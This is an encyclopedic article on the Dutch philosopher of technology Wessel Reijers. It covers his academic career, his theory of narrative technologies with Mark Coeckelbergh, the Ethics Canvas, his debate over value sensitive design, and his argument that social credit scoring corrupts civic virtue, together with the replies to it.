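# Wessel Reijers: career and work in the philosophy of technology

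## Who is Wessel Reijers, and where has he worked?

Wessel Reijers is a Dutch philosopher of technology at Paderborn University in Germany. He writes about how technologies change the way people understand their lives and act as citizens. He and the Vienna philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh developed the idea of narrative technologies, which holds that technologies organise people, things and events in time much as a plot does. Reijers has also written about social credit systems, which track and score citizens' behaviour and reward or punish them accordingly. He argues that these systems corrupt civic virtue, the dispositions that make someone a good citizen. In recent papers, he judges explanations of AI decisions by the civic virtues they cultivate.

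Reijers has worked at universities in Ireland, Italy, Austria and Germany. Large research grants on citizenship, blockchains and explainable AI paid for much of that work, and they partly explain the order in which he took up his themes.

### Twente and Dublin

Reijers took his master's degree in Philosophy of Science, Technology and Society, cum laude, at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, according to DCU Institute for Ethics' *Former PhD Students*. His thesis, *Critique of digital money* (2014), dealt with cryptocurrencies, algorithmic trading and digital derivatives. He asked how the technological form of money alters its meaning and use, and how this alters power relations in society. Much of his later work similarly examines how other technologies change meaning and how that changes power relations.

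At Twente, Reijers also encountered postphenomenology, a school of thought that studies how devices shape what their users perceive and do. Peter-Paul Verbeek, one of its leading figures, taught there and supported him after his degree. Philip Brey, another Twente philosopher, later brought him into SATORI, a large European project, and supported his research on methods for doing ethics.

Reijers also found his most important collaborator, Coeckelbergh, through his interest in money. In 2015 he reviewed Coeckelbergh's *Money Machines*, a book on electronic finance, for *Ethics and Information Technology*, and credited him with having identified "a new branch of research in the philosophy of technology". By the following year they had published two joint papers, one setting out the theory of narrative technologies and the other applying it to blockchains. Coeckelbergh is Professor of Philosophy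 of Media and Technology at the University of Vienna, and Reijers went there for a research stay with him during the doctorate. Coeckelbergh helped him build the narrative framework, which Reijers traces in his dissertation's acknowledgements to their shared love of the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur.

Reijers received his doctorate from Dublin City University's School of Computing in March 2019. His dissertation, *Practicing narrative virtue ethics of technology in research and innovation* (2019), offers research teams a way of doing ethics on their own projects. His supervisors were Bert Gordijn, an ethicist at Dublin City University, and Declan O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin. He worked at the ADAPT Centre, a centre for digital content technology that is funded by Science Foundation Ireland and includes both universities. There he was one of a small group of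 software developers and researchers who built the Ethics Canvas, a one-page tool for teams to discuss the ethical impacts of their own work. The tool's website, ADAPT Centre's *The Ethics Canvas*, lists him as "concept developer, ethics". The dissertation is practical, ending in a procedure and a printable sheet, probably in part because he did his doctorate in a computing school.

### Florence and Vienna

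Reijers had already left for Italy when he received the degree. The Robert Schuman Centre's factsheet of September 2018 lists him among its new Max Weber Fellows, with the project "Governance Technology: Mediating global citizenship". The centre is part of the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, a postgraduate university set up jointly by European states, and the Max Weber Programme is the EUI's scheme for postdoctoral researchers. He was a fellow in the 2018/2019 and 2019/2020 cohorts, according to the EUI's *Max Weber Alumni Bio*, and then a research associate.

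In Florence he joined Global Citizenship Governance, a group led by Liav Orgad, a legal scholar who works on migration, constitutional identity and the theory of citizenship. Orgad directed a project funded by the European Research Council, officially titled "Global Citizenship Law: International Migration and Constitutional Identity" (grant number 716350), which began in March 2017. States have long decided for themselves who may become a citizen, with little interference from international law, and Orgad aimed to work out what common legal standards for gaining and losing citizenship would look like.

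The original proposal looked for lessons in the history of citizenship, according to the project's report, *Global Citizenship Law*, on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research. During the project, the team decided it could learn as much from emerging technologies and set up a strand called CitTech to study "cybernetic, algorithmic, cloud, and genetic citizenship". Reijers turned to social credit in this setting. Orgad contributed the legal question of what a state may ask of a "good citizen", which was of obvious use to Reijers as a philosopher interested in virtue.

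The third main collaborator, Primavera De Filippi, was a visiting fellow in the same group. She works on blockchain technology and law, and on how communities make decisions together. She, Orgad and Reijers wrote *Now the Code Runs Itself* (2018) with five others, a paper on blockchain governance that CORDIS lists among the results of the citizenship grant. De Filippi then won a European Research Council grant of her own (number 865856) for BlockchainGov, which ran from January 2021 to December 2025. The project was about how blockchains affect existing institutions, and whether they disperse power or only transfer it to new holders. Reijers was a research associate on the project, and wrote the book *Blockchain Governance* with De Filippi and the legal scholar Morshed Mannan.

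He next held a postdoctoral post at the University of Vienna, apparently at some point between 2021 and 2024. University of Vienna's *Wessel Reijers* gives no dates for the post, but it describes his Florence posts as past and includes *Interpreting Technology*, a 2021 book he edited with Coeckelbergh and Alberto Romele. By March 2024 he was giving Paderborn as his address. According to the BlockchainGov project's report, CORDIS's *In Blockchain We Trust(Less)*, one of the project's postdoctoral researchers had gone to a long-term research position at Vienna. The report doesn't name the researcher, but it may well be Reijers, in which case he did not stay long term.

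Reijers has also advised outside academia. The ethics consultancy Principia lists him as a Senior Associate who turns ethical and political theory into practical applications for engineers and policy makers. The Org's *Wessel Reijers*, an entry in a commercial directory of company staff, dates the role from April 2019. Principia's profile still gives Vienna as his university, so it is some years old and is weak evidence that he works for the firm today.

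### Paderborn

Reijers is a postdoctoral researcher in Paderborn University's Department of Media Studies, according to the university's page *Dr. Wessel Reijers*, which also mentions visiting positions at the Technion in Haifa and at the EUI. He still appears to be at Paderborn in late 2026, with no later move on record. The university's *TRR 318-2* lists him, under "Digital Humanities", on the team of a research centre project that runs from January 2026 to June 2029, and its publication list credits a 2026 article of his to the same centre.

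Paderborn runs the centre, TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability", with Bielefeld University, and the German Research Foundation has funded it since 2021. Explainable AI refers to methods meant to give people reasons for an AI system's decisions. Researchers at TRR 318 study explaining as a joint activity in which the user takes part, whereas much of the field treats an explanation as something a system delivers to a user.

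Reijers works in project B06, on the ethics of explainable AI, under Tobias Matzner and Suzana Alpsancar. Matzner comes from media studies, and his side of the project examines the hospital, school or police force in which somebody has to act on an AI system's output. Alpsancar is a philosopher who has written on the different purposes for which people want explainable AI. In the first phase, from July 2023 to the end of 2025, the team questioned the common assumption that explanations of AI decisions are desirable in principle. They found that explanations have several distinct purposes (functional, economic, epistemic and ethical-political), according to the Heinz Nixdorf Institute's *Research in Focus*, and concluded that existing techniques do not adequately address that variety. For the second phase they have chosen scenarios from medicine, education and policing.

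In the second phase of B06, the team plans to rework value sensitive design, an established method for building chosen values such as privacy into a technology from the start. Reijers and Gordijn criticised this method in 2019 and proposed replacing it with one centred on virtue rather than value. The team has kept the older method's name, but now intends to study how explainable AI affects "epistemic and civic virtues" inside organisations. That language is much closer to Reijers's own, though he may not have chosen the wording.

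### The ideas he works with

Hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, began as a discipline for reading difficult texts, chiefly scripture and law. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, philosophers extended it to human action and experience. They reasoned that people experience the world as already interpreted, through a language and stories they did not invent, rather than first registering bare facts and then giving them meaning.

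Among hermeneutic philosophers, Reijers draws most on Paul Ricoeur (1913–2005). In *Time and Narrative*, published in the 1980s, Ricoeur argued that people make sense of time largely by telling stories. For example, a fall on the stairs, an ambulance, an operation and a missed wedding become the story of one accident when somebody arranges them so that each leads to the next and the whole has a beginning and an end. Ricoeur called this emplotment. He thought that people understand their own actions in the same way, even those nobody writes down, so the structure of a story can serve as a model for the structure of a practice. He worked mainly with texts, especially novels and histories. Reijers and Coeckelbergh added the question of whether a machine can do anything comparable.

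Virtue ethics starts from good character and the good life, while rival approaches start from rules or outcomes. It goes back to Aristotle, for whom a virtue such as courage or justice is a settled disposition to feel and act well. People acquire virtues by practice, as builders learn by building, and need practical judgement to see what a virtue requires in a particular case. In slides for a March 2017 talk on his doctoral work, Reijers wrote that someone who looks only at actions asks, "Did she do something wrong?", while the virtue ethicist asks, "How can we help her to do things right?"

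Alasdair MacIntyre revived this tradition in *After Virtue* (1981) and gave it a social form. He argued that people develop virtues inside practices, which are complex cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence, such as chess, farming or medicine. A practice has internal goods, which a person can gain only by taking part in it well. Money and reputation are external goods, since there are always other ways to get them. In MacIntyre's example, an adult bribes a child with sweets to play chess. While the child plays only for the sweets, they have every reason to cheat if they can. Once they care about the analytical skill and competitive intensity of chess, they defeat only themselves by cheating. MacIntyre added that a practice makes sense as part of a whole life, and that a life has the unity of a story. He and Ricoeur agree on this, and Reijers's doctoral work starts from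 that agreement.

Reijers used driving as his example in the 2017 talk. Changing gear is a basic action. Stopping at a traffic light is a chain of such actions that makes sense only as part of "the traffic". Driving a car is a practice, with a place in the driver's plans and ultimately in some notion of the good life, for which Reijers suggested sustainable transport. Asking what virtuous driving would be makes sense only if we consider all these levels.

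Shannon Vallor brought virtue ethics into the ethics of technology with *Technology and the Virtues* (2016). She argued that because nobody can foresee what new technologies will do to society, a condition she called acute technosocial opacity, it is safer to cultivate people who can respond well to surprises than to draw up rules in advance. She drew on Confucian and Buddhist ethics as well as Aristotle, partly to answer the charge that the virtues are specific to one culture. Reijers adopted much of this but objected that Vallor concentrates on human agency and doesn't explain how technologies themselves shape the virtues people acquire. He turned to Ricoeur for that explanation. Ricoeur also described the aim of ethics as the good life, with and for others, in just institutions, and Reijers used the last part of that formula to move from personal character to politics.

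Reijers draws on Hannah Arendt for his understanding of politics. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she divided active life into labour, work and action. Labour meets the needs of the body and never ends. Work produces lasting things, such as tables, houses or laws. Action happens when people speak and act before one another as equals, and so show who they are. It needs plurality, because nobody can act in this sense alone. It also always begins something new, so nobody can predict or control where it will lead. Arendt contrasted action with behaviour, the regular, predictable conduct that statisticians can measure. She worried that modern society had come to expect behaviour from its members and leave little room for action.

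A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep under common rules, with no single keeper. The first was invented with Bitcoin in 2008. Users send transactions to the network, and its computers group them into blocks. Each new block contains a short code calculated from the contents of the previous block. If someone alters an old entry, the code no longer matches, and every later block must be recalculated. The other computers have their own copies and will reject a version that breaks the rules.

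CORDIS overstates the case when it describes the result as "incorruptible". In Bitcoin, the right to add the next block goes to whoever first solves a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power, so anyone with more than half of the network's computing power could rewrite the recent transaction history. The expense of doing so protects the record. Later blockchains such as Ethereum also store small programs, called smart contracts, that carry out an agreement automatically once its conditions are met. The system's rules are also software, which people write, argue about and sometimes change.

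## How can a technology work like a story, and what method follows?

Reijers opens his dissertation by asking what people owe to future generations because of climate change, whether they may enhance their bodies and minds without limit, and whether they have a duty to reduce the dangers of an all-powerful artificial intelligence. He then sets these large questions aside, because most people never have to answer them, and turns to the smaller ones people face, often at work. For example, a banker wonders why her software so often advises against loans to members of one racial minority, and a doctor with a growing number of patients has to choose between hiring people and buying care robots.

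He thinks many such problems first arise where people develop new technology, so he wants researchers and engineers to do ethics there, as part of their ordinary work. This required an account of what a technology does to its users, and he built one from Ricoeur's theory of stories.

### How a plot changes its reader

Ricoeur described three stages. In the first, prefiguration, readers start with the understanding of the world that they already have. Travellers at passport control, for example, know what the "EU" sign over a desk means and that they should hand over their passport when asked. In the second stage, configuration, the plot arranges characters, aims and events into a whole. In *Oedipus Rex*, a prophecy, a killing and a man's attempt to escape his fate become one story, with an ending that the audience finds surprising but can accept. In the third stage, refiguration, readers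 take the story back into their own lives. Someone who has read Plato's allegory of the cave may begin to suspect that their own experiences are only shadows. Readers bring that changed understanding to the next story, so the process is circular.

A plot involves two kinds of time. Events follow one another, but they also belong to a whole, so an early event can gain its meaning from the ending and a storyteller can jump backwards. Ricoeur also insisted that a text needs somebody to follow the story, and he called the result the joint work of text and reader.

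### From texts to technologies

Postphenomenologists, whose work Reijers knew from Twente, sort devices by their relation to the user. People wear glasses almost as part of the body, read a thermometer to learn the temperature, and deal with a cash machine somewhat as they would with another person. Verbeek applied this to morality. For instance, an ultrasound scan makes a foetus visible and so gives the parents a new kind of responsibility for its health.

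Reijers accepts that devices have such effects but finds two gaps in postphenomenology. It neglects language, even though reading Orwell's *1984* changes how someone looks at a security camera. It also concentrates on one person and one device. Taking cash from a machine makes sense only because a whole society accepts the money, and postphenomenologists don't explain how the single act depends on that acceptance.

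In their 2016 paper on narrative technologies, Reijers and Coeckelbergh argued that using a technology resembles reading. Other scholars had observed that people tell stories about technologies, but the two argued that a technology in use itself arranges events into a plot. Learner drivers, for example, already have ideas about cars and traffic. Driving then joins starting the engine, adjusting the mirrors and responding to other drivers into one activity, and afterwards they understand traffic differently. The car needs a driver to do this, as a book needs a reader. Reijers also holds that technologies supply necessary but never sufficient conditions for what people do with them, so the car doesn't determine what happens.

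In the dissertation he compares technologies by four concepts: textuality, literacy, temporality and distancing. Blockchains can illustrate all four.

Textuality is the extent to which a technology keeps arranging people and events during use, as a text does for its reader. A new bridge over the Rhine changes how people think about the land on the far side, but after a few generations they take it for granted. A cryptocurrency arranges people and events anew with every payment. It makes people senders, recipients or miners (who run the computers that check transactions, and earn a reward for it), and it fixes what each must do before money can move. Textuality also affects the research method. Scholars can learn a lot about a text-like technology by interpreting its design, but for a hammer they must rely mostly on what people tell them about using it.

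Literacy is the extent to which people can take part in this arranging, and it depends on the design as well as on their skill. Bitcoin's developers can rewrite its rules, and ordinary users can follow them through an app. Many other people know Bitcoin only by reputation, as somebody who calls a camera Orwellian without having read *1984* knows the book. Politicians in this last group can still tax or ban the currency. In a similar point about military drones, Reijers says that an outsider with political power can change the circumstances in which others write the plot but cannot help write it.

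Temporality is about how strictly a technology orders events. A miller has to release the brake before the sails can turn, but can arrange most of the other work freely. Bitcoin users have less freedom. They follow a set series of steps, such as logging in to a wallet and then entering an address, and the network records their payments in a fixed sequence. Ricoeur argued that historians connect past events to public time through dates, the succession of generations, and traces such as documents. Reijers finds all three in Bitcoin. The network timestamps each transaction, the software goes through successive versions, and every signed transaction remains as a trace. He therefore calls blockchains "history machines".

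Distancing is the extent to which a technology removes its users from the people whose actions it arranges. Historians do something similar when they write that Germany signed a treaty, using the country to stand for particular officials. Reijers's main example is the trade in derivatives. A rice farmer agrees to sell a future harvest at a fixed price, and the contract becomes one of many that traders handle without thinking of any farm. But if the local exchange collapses, explaining why means going back to the farmers and the drought that hit them. A blockchain creates the same kind of distance. The record shows that one address paid another, but usually not whether the payment was a wage, a gift or a ransom.

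Smart contracts extend this to promises. Suppose the farmer and the buyer write their deal as a smart contract with a penalty for late delivery, and then a flood delays the harvest. Under an ordinary contract, the buyer could decide to wait a week, and the farmer would remember it. Under the smart contract, the program takes the penalty on the due date unless its author allowed for floods. The buyer loses a chance to be generous and earn the farmer's gratitude. On this account, a payment system can change how people come to trust each other even when it works as intended.

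One might object that a blockchain is a poor example of a story because its record is a sequence of entries with no ending. It has the first of Ricoeur's two kinds of time but hardly the second. Reijers can reply that his distinctions are matters of degree and that Bitcoin lies near the rigid end. This reply works better for a single payment, which has a beginning, a middle and an end for the payer, than for the record as a whole. And if a fixed order of steps is enough for a plot, then a washing machine has one too, and calling a technology "narrative" tells us less about it.

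Ricoeur's ideas also allow a more cautious approach, which doesn't need the claim that machines make plots. Nascimento (2019), in *Technologies, Narratives, and Practical Wisdom*, treats technologies as something like characters in the stories people tell about them, and recommends that developers use fiction to explore consequences. Engineers working on fast mobile video, for instance, would imagine both a serial killer broadcasting a crime to millions and surgeons saving patients from a distance. However, this method only covers consequences that developers think of, while Reijers and Coeckelbergh want to uncover effects that people may not notice even as they use a device.

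### Why he adds virtue

Reijers points out that no moral judgement follows directly from the four concepts. Distance from particular people may suit a monetary system but do harm in a care home. He therefore combined the theory with virtue ethics, which he preferred to its rivals for several reasons. Like Vallor, he doubted that people can judge new technologies by their outcomes, since nobody assessing a new factory in the industrial revolution could have considered climate change. Rules work well for some purposes, such as data protection, but no general rule covers everything people do with a tweet. Care ethics, which starts from close personal relations, gives too little guidance about strangers and large technical systems.

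He admits that virtue ethics has its own limits. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he allows that technology might create existential threats that humans are not morally or intellectually equipped to handle. He answers that institutions let people do more than any individual could alone. This only partly answers the questions he began with, because it gives no particular reason to think that institutions could cope with an all-powerful AI.

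Reijers adopts Vallor's list of twelve virtues almost unchanged, replacing empathy with friendship and wisdom with prudence. He disagrees with how she treats the circumstances in which people act, and uses Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments to argue the point. Milgram's subjects believed that they were giving electric shocks to a man in another room. Of 40 subjects, 33 continued after the man first protested, and 26 continued through his screams and final silence. Some psychologists conclude that good and bad conduct depend more on the situation than on character. Vallor replies that virtue is exemplary rather than typical, so the minority who refused are enough to vindicate it.

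Reijers finds this unsatisfactory, because a society cannot rely on a small minority to behave well. He points instead to the apparatus, which let the subjects raise the voltage in small steps and gave them no sense of the harm, and to the wall that separated them from the victim. Fewer people obeyed in Milgram's variations where the victim sat in the same room, which supports Reijers's view. Designers can therefore make courage easier or harder for the users of a device, but Vallor gives them no systematic guidance on how to do so.

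Designers also need some idea of what to aim for. MacIntyre tied practices to the stories and traditions of a moral community, but Reijers worries that this leaves too little room for judging the community itself. Ricoeur gave fiction a larger role, which helps explain how people can come to see an accepted practice as wrong. *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, for example, challenged slave-owning, which many of its readers' communities accepted.

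Skill alone doesn't make work good. In an example that Reijers takes from Martin Heidegger's lectures on Aristotle, a saddler's work serves the cavalry, which serves the city in war, so the value of a good saddle depends partly on what the city does with it. A thief, too, can be alert and successful at his trade. Reijers uses Ricoeur's formula to describe the end that skilled work should finally serve: the good life, with and for others, in just institutions. For an engineer who writes payment software, the formula covers what she regards as good work and how it fits into her life, what she owes the people who will depend on the software, and whether the resulting system treats them fairly. Following Ricoeur, Reijers also borrows Kant's idea that duties limit what people may do to each other, even in pursuit of something good.

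### The method and the Ethics Canvas

Reijers began his search for a method by reviewing what others had proposed, and published the review with six co-authors in 2017. They searched three academic databases, mostly in October 2015, and got 2,626 results, including duplicates. After screening titles and abstracts, they had 73 separate sources, and they found 63 more through the reference lists. These 136 sources contained 35 methods for doing ethics in research and innovation. Eight were for the start of a project, before design begins, 14 were for the design stage, and 13 were for technologies that already exist. The search covered only work in English and leaned towards the ethics of technology, so it probably missed some methods.

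The team found several recurring faults. Methods for the early stage often relied on predictions that nobody can make with confidence. Many other methods gave users a list of values without justifying the choice or offering a way to settle conflicts between values, such as privacy and security. Authors regularly recommended involving stakeholders, but few explained how to choose them or run the discussion.

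Reijers responds with a method of nine stages in three phases, which he illustrates with personalisation technology at border controls. A team first gathers and interprets stories about a technology. It then works out which practices the technology is part of and how it affects them. Finally, it judges those practices by Ricoeur's ethical aim and recommends changes, which need not be to the device itself. Reijers's recommendations include an ethical oath, civic education and democratic decision-making in research and innovation. An oath fits his theory well because it commits people to acting well in situations nobody has foreseen. The other two proposals come from the concern with just institutions and anticipate Reijers's later work on citizenship.

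The Ethics Canvas puts one step of the method into practice. Reijers and his colleagues wanted researchers to be able to use it without knowing ethical theory, so they borrowed its format from the Business Model Canvas, a chart on which companies sketch how a business will work. A team fills in boxes on whom its project will affect, how those people's behaviour and relations may change, what could go wrong, and what the team can do about it.

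The developers intended the Canvas for research teams and classrooms at the ADAPT Centre. They evaluated it with a questionnaire, in which people who had used it in their projects said how useful they found it. Reijers describes the evaluation as exploratory. The answers can show whether users thought the exercise was worth their time, but not whether a team noticed more ethical problems than it would have with a simple checklist, or whether any project changed as a result. To find that out, the developers would have to compare teams with and without the Canvas and follow their projects for some time.

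The results are also weak evidence for or against the narrative theory. The team developed the Canvas in parallel with the theory, and Reijers acknowledges that the Canvas does not yet follow the method he drew from Ricoeur. A research group could therefore find the Canvas very useful and still reject his account of plots.

*Narrative and Technology Ethics* (Reijers and Coeckelbergh, 2020) combines the theory, the virtue ethics and a practical method. In it, Reijers and Coeckelbergh put their central claim more boldly, proposing that technologies "tell stories" as novels and films do. Romele, their co-editor on *Interpreting Technology*, called the method "elegant and easy-to-apply" in an endorsement for the publisher. He is hardly an independent judge, and trials with research teams are needed to show how easily they can apply the method. Reijers and Coeckelbergh have since written a textbook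 with Mark Thomas Young, *Introduction to the Ethics of Emerging Technologies* (2025).

### Virtues or values in design

Reijers had meanwhile used virtue ethics to criticise value sensitive design, one of the best-known methods in his review. Batya Friedman developed the method at the University of Washington in the early 1990s. Designers who follow it define the values at stake in a project, study what the people concerned think of those values, and examine how technical features support or hinder them.

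Reijers and Gordijn (2019), in *Moving from value sensitive design to virtuous practice design*, criticise value sensitive design on two grounds. First, Friedman and her colleagues define values broadly, as what people consider important in life, so designers may end up serving mere preferences, while a ready-made list of values may be arbitrary. Second, designers who look for values only in the product will overlook the training, laws and codes of conduct that also shape how people use it.

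In virtuous practice design, Reijers and Gordijn's alternative to value sensitive design, researchers collect stories from people who make, use or govern a technology. They use Vallor's virtues to examine the practices in those stories, then recommend changes to the design or to training, education and regulation. Reijers and Gordijn tried this on military drones, using a narrative interview. For drones, recommendations could concern pilots' education as well as the controls. A single case can illustrate the procedure, but it can't show that the method finds problems that value sensitive design misses.

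Umbrello (2020), in *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design*, accepts that the emphasis on values leaves a gap, but doubts that filling it requires a new approach. He argues that Reijers and Gordijn criticise an outdated version of value sensitive design. By 2019 its founders counted at least fourteen methods within it and had committed themselves to human well-being, justice and dignity as universal values. Other researchers had already combined it with just war theory, to design the interface of a missile system, and with care ethics, to design robots for the elderly. Umbrello adds that virtuous practice design gives engineers no clear directive that they could build into their work. He concludes that it offers nothing that recent value sensitive design lacks.

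He argues persuasively that the two approaches can work together, and he rightly notes that Reijers and Gordijn waver between replacing value sensitive design and improving it. He is less convincing about the moral basis of value sensitive design. If designers can combine it with any moral theory, they still have to choose one, and the method doesn't include a way to choose. Three universal values narrow the choice but don't determine what to do when justice and well-being conflict.

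Virtue ethics doesn't obviously handle such conflicts better. Reijers suggests in the dissertation that it escapes them because it starts from a person's character, but honesty and care can still require different things of a doctor. A virtue ethicist would leave the decision to the doctor's practical judgement, which is reasonable advice but very hard to turn into instructions for an engineer. Umbrello seems to be right about this, and the Paderborn team's choice to keep value sensitive design is closer to his position than to the one Reijers and Gordijn took in 2019.

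## Why does he think that scoring citizens corrupts civic virtue?

At the European University Institute, Reijers moved from studying engineers who want to do good work to studying China's attempt to create good citizens. In 2014 China's State Council published a plan for a Social Credit System, meant to make people and companies more trustworthy. The council promised a society in which "keeping trust is glorious and breaking trust is disgraceful". Reijers, who cares about civic virtue, concluded that such systems damage the virtue they are supposed to promote.

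He made his case in June 2019 in *How to Make the Perfect Citizen?*, the opening post of an online symposium. Jens van 't Klooster, another Max Weber Fellow, wrote the opposing post, and more than a dozen scholars replied. Orgad and Reijers published the exchange that November as *A Dystopian Future?* (2019).

Reijers defines a social credit system as any system of governance that tracks citizens' behaviour through state or private surveillance, scores them, and rewards or punishes them according to their scores. Many ordinary schemes come close to this, such as Uber's passenger ratings and penalty points on driving licences. He thinks social credit differs from these in two ways. The score draws on many kinds of behaviour and reflects who someone is over time, and so their moral character. It also applies to the person as a citizen, whereas an Uber rating applies to them only as a passenger.

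He compares the score to a criminal record. States put major crimes on a permanent record but leave out minor offences, because the record affects how other people judge someone as a citizen. Social credit puts everyday behaviour on such a record too, so jaywalking could affect whether someone can buy a train ticket.

### The arguments from Aristotle and Arendt

Aristotle distinguished three things that people ultimately seek: pleasure, honour and eudaimonia, or living well. Pleasure depends on an outside stimulus and honour on other people's approval, but someone who acts courageously achieves the aim of courage in the act itself. Reijers argues that a score draws people towards pleasure and honour. Residents who clean up the neighbourhood to get its highest score want honour. Those who do it for a discount want pleasure, and those who do it to stay off a blacklist fear pain. None of them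 are exercising civic virtue, even if the streets are just as clean.

Jelena Džankić, a citizenship scholar at the EUI, supported his argument with two invented cases. Jack sees an elderly woman having a heart attack across the street. He would earn nothing for helping her and would lose points for crossing illegally, so a perfect citizen would walk on. Jill, a taxi driver, loses points for being rude to her customers and gives blood to earn them back.

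However, people often come to a virtue through rewards. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, and the child in MacIntyre's example begins playing chess for sweets. Orgad's closing contribution to the symposium, *Social Credit Systems*, describes schemes in some European towns, including Cascais in Portugal, that give residents points for deeds such as helping the elderly. Residents can exchange the points for bus rides or tickets to cultural events. The organisers hope that the incentives will likewise create a culture of taking part in time.

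Reijers must therefore also claim that a score keeps people from ever caring about good deeds for their own sake. This is plausible for a score that is permanent and covers most of life, because the state keeps scoring people, whereas an adult who gives a child sweets for playing chess can stop once the child likes the game. But he gives no evidence that people under such schemes become less public-spirited, and testing this would take a study of their behaviour over several years.

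He takes his other argument about virtue from Arendt. He says that people act virtuously in public by distinguishing themselves, often by doing something nobody expected. Officials who score citizens must list good and bad deeds in advance, and they can only list what they expect and can measure. A scoring system therefore rewards conformity. Officials can give points for a donation to charity, for instance, but donors don't distinguish themselves by making one.

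Alberto Romele, later his co-editor, replied that no action is free of interest. In his view, people raised in the liberal tradition learn to admire those who stand out, and win one another's approval by standing out themselves. He thinks Chinese social credit trains people in much the same way but favours convention. Romele doesn't defend the system, which he considers a means of domination and exclusion, but he thinks it scandalises Westerners because it exposes an illusion about their own freedom.

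Romele is right that Reijers's standard has a history, but that does not make it a bad standard. Its very high bar is a more practical problem. People who vote, pay their taxes and turn up for jury service are doing what everyone expects of them, and most of us would call them good citizens. Reijers later made room for them by giving civic virtue an everyday side as well as an exceptional one.

### Civic life as labour, and citizens as material

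Reijers also argues that social credit tends towards dictatorship, because it turns what Arendt called action into labour, which people do out of necessity. A citizen may choose whether to give to charity, but once train tickets and discounts depend on her score, she can't ignore it. Her public acts become another way of making a living, and she has less freedom for politics.

His point about rulers starts from Plato, who likened the ideal statesman to a craftsman. A craftsman has full control over his materials and decides what the finished object is for. Reijers says that a government using social credit treats citizens like those materials, as means to an end it has chosen, which in China is social order and the power of the Communist Party. A factory owner also uses workers as means, but they are free of him when they go home, whereas citizens are still under their government there.

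Reijers qualified these conclusions in two ways. He granted that Western political philosophy may be incompatible in some respects with Confucian thought. He also found scoring less problematic if it covers few activities or applies to people only in a limited role, such as road user.

In *A Déjà Vu?* (2019), the legal scholar Yongxi Chen traces the system's main features to Legalism, a rival of Confucianism that wanted the ruler to control all conduct through fixed rules and harsh penalties. Confucians kept moral principles apart from the ruler's orders and put moral education before punishment. Chen counted 38 agreements between ministries on joint punishments and only five on joint rewards. If he is right, Confucians would have their own reasons to object to the system.

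### Are markets any better?

Van 't Klooster replied that Reijers was holding social credit to a standard that nobody applies to markets. Markets also shape citizens, mainly by rewarding skill at anticipating prices. People who work diligently all their lives are rarely the best paid, and much depends on what their parents did. Philosophers as far apart as John Rawls and Friedrich Hayek stopped expecting markets to reward virtue and asked only whether the outcomes were justifiable.

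Van 't Klooster thinks social credit does well enough by that test. A democratic version might even be fairer than a market, because citizens could decide together which conduct deserves a reward. He accepts that people in China could not appeal against their ratings and that the rules were often opaque, but he blames this on the political institutions around the system.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks that social credit distributes rewards unfairly. But Reijers is worried about people's reasons for acting, and a fairer system would still reward them for virtue. Cristie Ford, a law professor, adds that markets exist for exchange, not to give people what they morally deserve. A low wage can make someone's life very hard, but it doesn't officially mark her as a bad citizen. Still, van 't Klooster's comparison shows that the argument from Aristotle also counts against performance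 pay and university rankings, if people come to care more about the number than the work.

Jiahong Chen, another legal scholar in the symposium, doubts that democratic control would limit such a system. He argues that officials who have a points scheme will want to use it for other policies, and imagines a local government that gives credit for buying local products. In *The rise of cybernetic citizenship* (2022), Reijers, Orgad and De Filippi list buying local products among the good deeds in the Cascais catalogue.

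### Does China have such a system?

Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, made the most damaging reply. In *Untrustworthy*, he argues that Reijers derived his criteria from neither Chinese law nor Chinese practice. He describes three separate parts of the system: financial credit reporting, much as in other countries; blacklists of people and companies that break laws and regulations, with agreements between agencies to penalise them jointly; and moral education in honesty and integrity.

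According to Daum, no high-level legal document mentions a social credit score. A few dozen regions had scoring schemes for "personal integrity", but these took points off for breaking the law, and the consequences were trivial compared with existing legal penalties, such as the criminal sentence for drunk driving. Most residents didn't know that the schemes existed. The famous bans on buying plane tickets came from a court blacklist of people who refused to comply with judgments. Daum therefore questions whether China's system would count as social credit under Reijers's definition.

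If he is right, the arguments still stand as warnings about any government that scores its citizens, because Reijers defined social credit in general terms. But they are weaker as criticism of China. People who repay a debt to stay off a blacklist act from fear of a penalty, but so do many people under any legal system, and Reijers doesn't object to law as such. Unlike a catalogue of good deeds, a list of offences also leaves people free to distinguish themselves in other ways. A local score can hardly turn civic life into labour if few residents have heard of it.

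The claim that the government treats citizens as material is easier to defend, because it depends on what the government is trying to do. The 2014 plan does aim to reform people's morals, as Daum's own account of moral education confirms. Reijers was also right that penalties spread from one activity to unrelated ones, even without a score to connect them. In Daum's example, a company blacklisted for selling tainted food may find it harder to get permission to trade securities. Yongxi Chen reports that people who hid a blood relation to their spouse when registering a marriage could lose their company's chance of trusted-trader status with customs.

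Chen also found that the ban on high-speed trains covered people fined for smoking on board, so Daum seems to have understated how widely such penalties apply. But a lawyer can object to these penalties as irrelevant or disproportionate without any theory of civic virtue.

### From social credit to cybernetic citizenship

Orgad and Reijers returned to the subject in a law journal article, also called *How to Make the Perfect Citizen?* (2021). They distinguish China's system from those of liberal democracies by asking whether a system covers all of life or a single field, whether its authority is central or dispersed and public or private, and whether it belongs to a democratic regime. An American credit score, for example, comes from a private company. As Orgad pointed out in 2019, it may keep someone from getting a loan, but it doesn't affect which school her child can attend.

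These are mostly differences of degree. In the abstract of an earlier draft, Orgad and Reijers called the Chinese system "not fundamentally different" from Western credit systems, but the published abstract omits those words. Using regime type as a standard is also a change from 2019, when Reijers wanted to assess social credit apart from the record of Xi Jinping's government. Ford objected that nobody could separate the system from the regime that produced it. By 2021 he had moved some way towards her view. Under the regime-type standard, the same points scheme could be acceptable in Portugal and objectionable in China.

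The article introduced the idea of cybernetic citizenship, which Reijers, Orgad and De Filippi developed the following year. Cybernetics is the study of how systems steer themselves by feedback. A tax office, for instance, may use past returns to predict who will file incorrectly, check those people more closely, and feed the results into its next predictions. *The rise of cybernetic citizenship* describes a move towards governing citizens in general by such feedback loops, and identifies three changes.

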